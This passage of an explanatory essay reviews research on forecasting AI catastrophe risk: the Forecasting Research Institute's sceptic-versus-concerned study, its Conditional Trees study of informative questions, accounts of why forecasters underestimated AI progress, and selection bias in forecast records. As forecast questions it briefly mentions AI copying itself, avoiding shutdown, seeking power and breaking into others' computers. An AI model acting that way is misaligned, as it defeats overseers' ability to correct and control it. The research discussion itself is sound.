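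The sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed each other's estimates. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

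The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If AI advanced for years without these abilities appearing, the concerned group would be reassured. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even 13 equally good questions with no overlap would only halve the disagreement.

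The questions overlap. An AI that seeks power is more likely to exist in a world where AI can write and run other AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not measure how closely such events were linked. The wording was also difficult. A reader of the institute's LessWrong post pointed out that one criterion, infiltrating secure private computing clusters, seemed much harder to meet than the others. An agent could also break into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, without being able to copy itself or avoid shutdown.

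Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes. This is a problem for the audits carried out so far, which mostly cover those topics. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That could be sensible if the peers had seen new evidence, but it could also lead a whole group to follow a few members who were wrong.

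Much of the disagreement was about events well after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

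They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Even if AI advances much faster than the sceptics expect, they could still be right about all three questions.

### Conditional trees

The institute tried another way to find informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. A typical interview followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates before 2100. At each step, the participant estimated how likely extinction would be if the event happened. Together,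 these estimates form a conditional tree, with each branch showing the risk after a particular series of events.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a smaller set, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. When someone's answers broke the rules of probability, the researchers asked them to revise. This check would have caught the inconsistency in Hickman's example of a one-in-a-million risk.

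To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each answer would be expected to remove. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. A certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The share of uncertainty that the answer removes, on average, is

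1 − (0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297)) / H(0.25) ≈ 0.05

or 5%. An event that would change someone's mind completely can still score close to zero if the person thinks it will almost certainly never happen.

The table gives the average scores for some of the questions. The expert column comes from a separate group of 11, of whom only four to six answered each question.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
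|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Heavy investment in AI, but poor signs for safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
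| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters, a statistically significant difference. Among those due later, theirs were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not significant. The interviews also produced a larger share of questions about alignment (20%, against 12% on the platforms) and about harm from AI (20% against 7%).

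The comparison is encouraging, but it depends heavily on one superforecaster. This person gave AI a 0.5% chance of shutting many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Their score for the question was 25%, and leaving it out lowers the average from 3.55% to about 0.5% across the other seven. That is still higher than the best platform question's 0.28%, but by much less. The advantage may also be smaller for experts, since the Metaculus question on intelligence parity was more informative to them than the one about a power-seeking AI.

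If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that there is no AGI at all. Conditional forecasts in general have this difficulty, because the condition may be evidence about something else.

Seven superforecasters also estimated the risk in 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four important events happening or not. Their average estimate before considering the scenarios was 0.94%. It rose to about 10%, or 10.7 times as high, if all four events happened, and fell to about 0.3% if none did. But the same people had averaged only 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two of them had since raised their estimates substantially, one from 1% to 4.2%, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to events or to the exercise making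 them think harder. The change in the average was larger than most single answers in the study were expected to cause.

A high score shows that people expect an answer to change their minds, not that the event is connected to extinction. The researchers could check in 2030 whether participants update as they said they would. Other people can already use the trees to find where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's structure and filling in one's own probabilities.

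### Why did forecasters keep underestimating AI?

In November 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both had kept underestimating AI progress. That summer, for example, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September, although formal validation could take several years.

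Alexander describes two explanations. The first, held by some experts, is that nothing is wrong with the forecasters' methods, since events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time. If four such events are independent, the chance that all four happen is 1 in 160,000, but if one cause drives them all, the chance is 1 in 20. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 could be one large piece of bad luck. On this view, AI forecasts should become about as reliable as other forecasts.

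The other explanation is that base rates mislead people about AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. People who reason from one big theory usually do worse, but in AI the theory that more computing power reliably produces more capable systems may have been the better guide. If so, forecasters will keep making the same mistake until they change their method.

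Forecasts made at different times can help separate these explanations. One surprise can make every earlier forecast wrong, but forecasters who know about it should not keep missing in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, collected misses from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even the aggressive *AI 2027* scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

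These repeated misses are some evidence that forecasters were not just unlucky once, though the same surge could have lasted several years and caused them all. The record is also less uniform than Alexander's "every year" suggests. Metaculus forecasters expected more developments by July 2021 than occurred. The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about two benchmarks for 2025 and too optimistic about a third.

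Todd's mistakes suggest a less dramatic version of the second explanation. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, when on a logarithmic scale the second is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors at the end of 2025. He still used past data, but chose a more recent period and a better scale.

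The sceptics in the 2023 study relied partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption misled them about AI capabilities, it may also have misled them about catastrophe. But it was a good guide to some effects of AI. Todd thinks he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So the misses on capabilities are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than superforecasters do, but a much weaker reason to multiply their estimates of extinction risk by the same factor.

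Alexander asked researchers at the institute whether an AI forecaster could avoid the problem by pretending to believe in rapid progress. They said the forecaster would just raise its answers to every AI question without working out what rapid progress implies. Asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived by 2030 may not work either, because about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers, unlike in the real world, can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

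### Who chooses the forecasts that people see?

All these calculations are valid only if the checker has seen the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones. Suppose 1,000 people each make five predictions by tossing a coin. About 31 will get all five right. If a checker picks one person in advance, a perfect record is up to 32 times as likely if that person has real foresight as it is if they are tossing a coin. But if the checker hears of someone only because all five of their predictions came true, the record is almost no evidence of skill.

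Forecasters also choose what to predict. Platforms usually let people skip questions, as McCaslin and colleagues note, so someone can keep a good average by answering only the easy ones. People who publish their own records can leave out the embarrassing forecasts. Todd included one he calls "woefully off", a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. That makes his account more credible, but he still decided which of his informal predictions to grade and how.

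The person who compiles a list of predictions can affect the result as much as the people who made them. Todd drew mostly on surveys and expert panels and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, while most of the failed predictions in Taylor's roundup had overestimated it. A reader would probably trust the sceptics more after seeing only Taylor's list than after seeing only Todd's.
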